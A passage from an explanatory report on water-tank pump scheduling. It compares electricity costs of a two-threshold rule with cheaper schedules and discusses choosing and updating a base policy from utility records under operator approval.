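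The tank example illustrates the possible savings. Suppose the station pays the tariff from the California-based study, which is $0.1194 per kilowatt-hour at peak, from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and $0.0244 at night. If the level is 3 metres at midnight, the two-threshold rule pumps from 4 a.m. to noon and from 8 p.m. to midnight. Two cheaper schedules use the same 240 kilowatt-hours and also return the level to 3 metres at midnight.

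| Schedule | Daytime pumping | Range of levels | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-threshold rule | 4 hours | 2–4 m | $13.46 |
| Cheapest within the rule's range | 2 hours | 2–4 m | $9.66 |
| One run from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. | None | 2–5 m | $5.86 |

Keeping strictly to the levels reached under the old rule gives up half of the possible saving. It also excludes a schedule that starts the pump only once and does not reduce the minimum reserve, though filling to 5 metres leaves less margin against overflow. The tank reaches neither 5 metres nor 1 metre under the old rule, so a measure of distance from that rule's levels cannot show that 5 metres in the morning is useful and 1 metre in the evening is risky.

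The choice of base policy can reduce this drawback. At the utility that Donâncio and colleagues describe, staff already fill the tank before the daily peak and generally use each pump at most once a day. Under a base policy drawn from their records, high morning levels would be common and frequent pump starts rare, as long as the state includes whether each pump is running. Records that include droughts, repairs and burst mains would widen the range of conditions covered, but the utility would have to remove days that its staff regard as mistakes.

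A utility could also change its schedule in stages, making each new schedule the base policy once its operators have accepted it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested an automatic version, in which the latest policy became the base policy after every round of training. In their simulators, this did not substantially improve on a fixed base policy, but no person reviewed the policies between rounds. In the tank example, operators could approve the higher morning level and reject a lower evening one before the next round.
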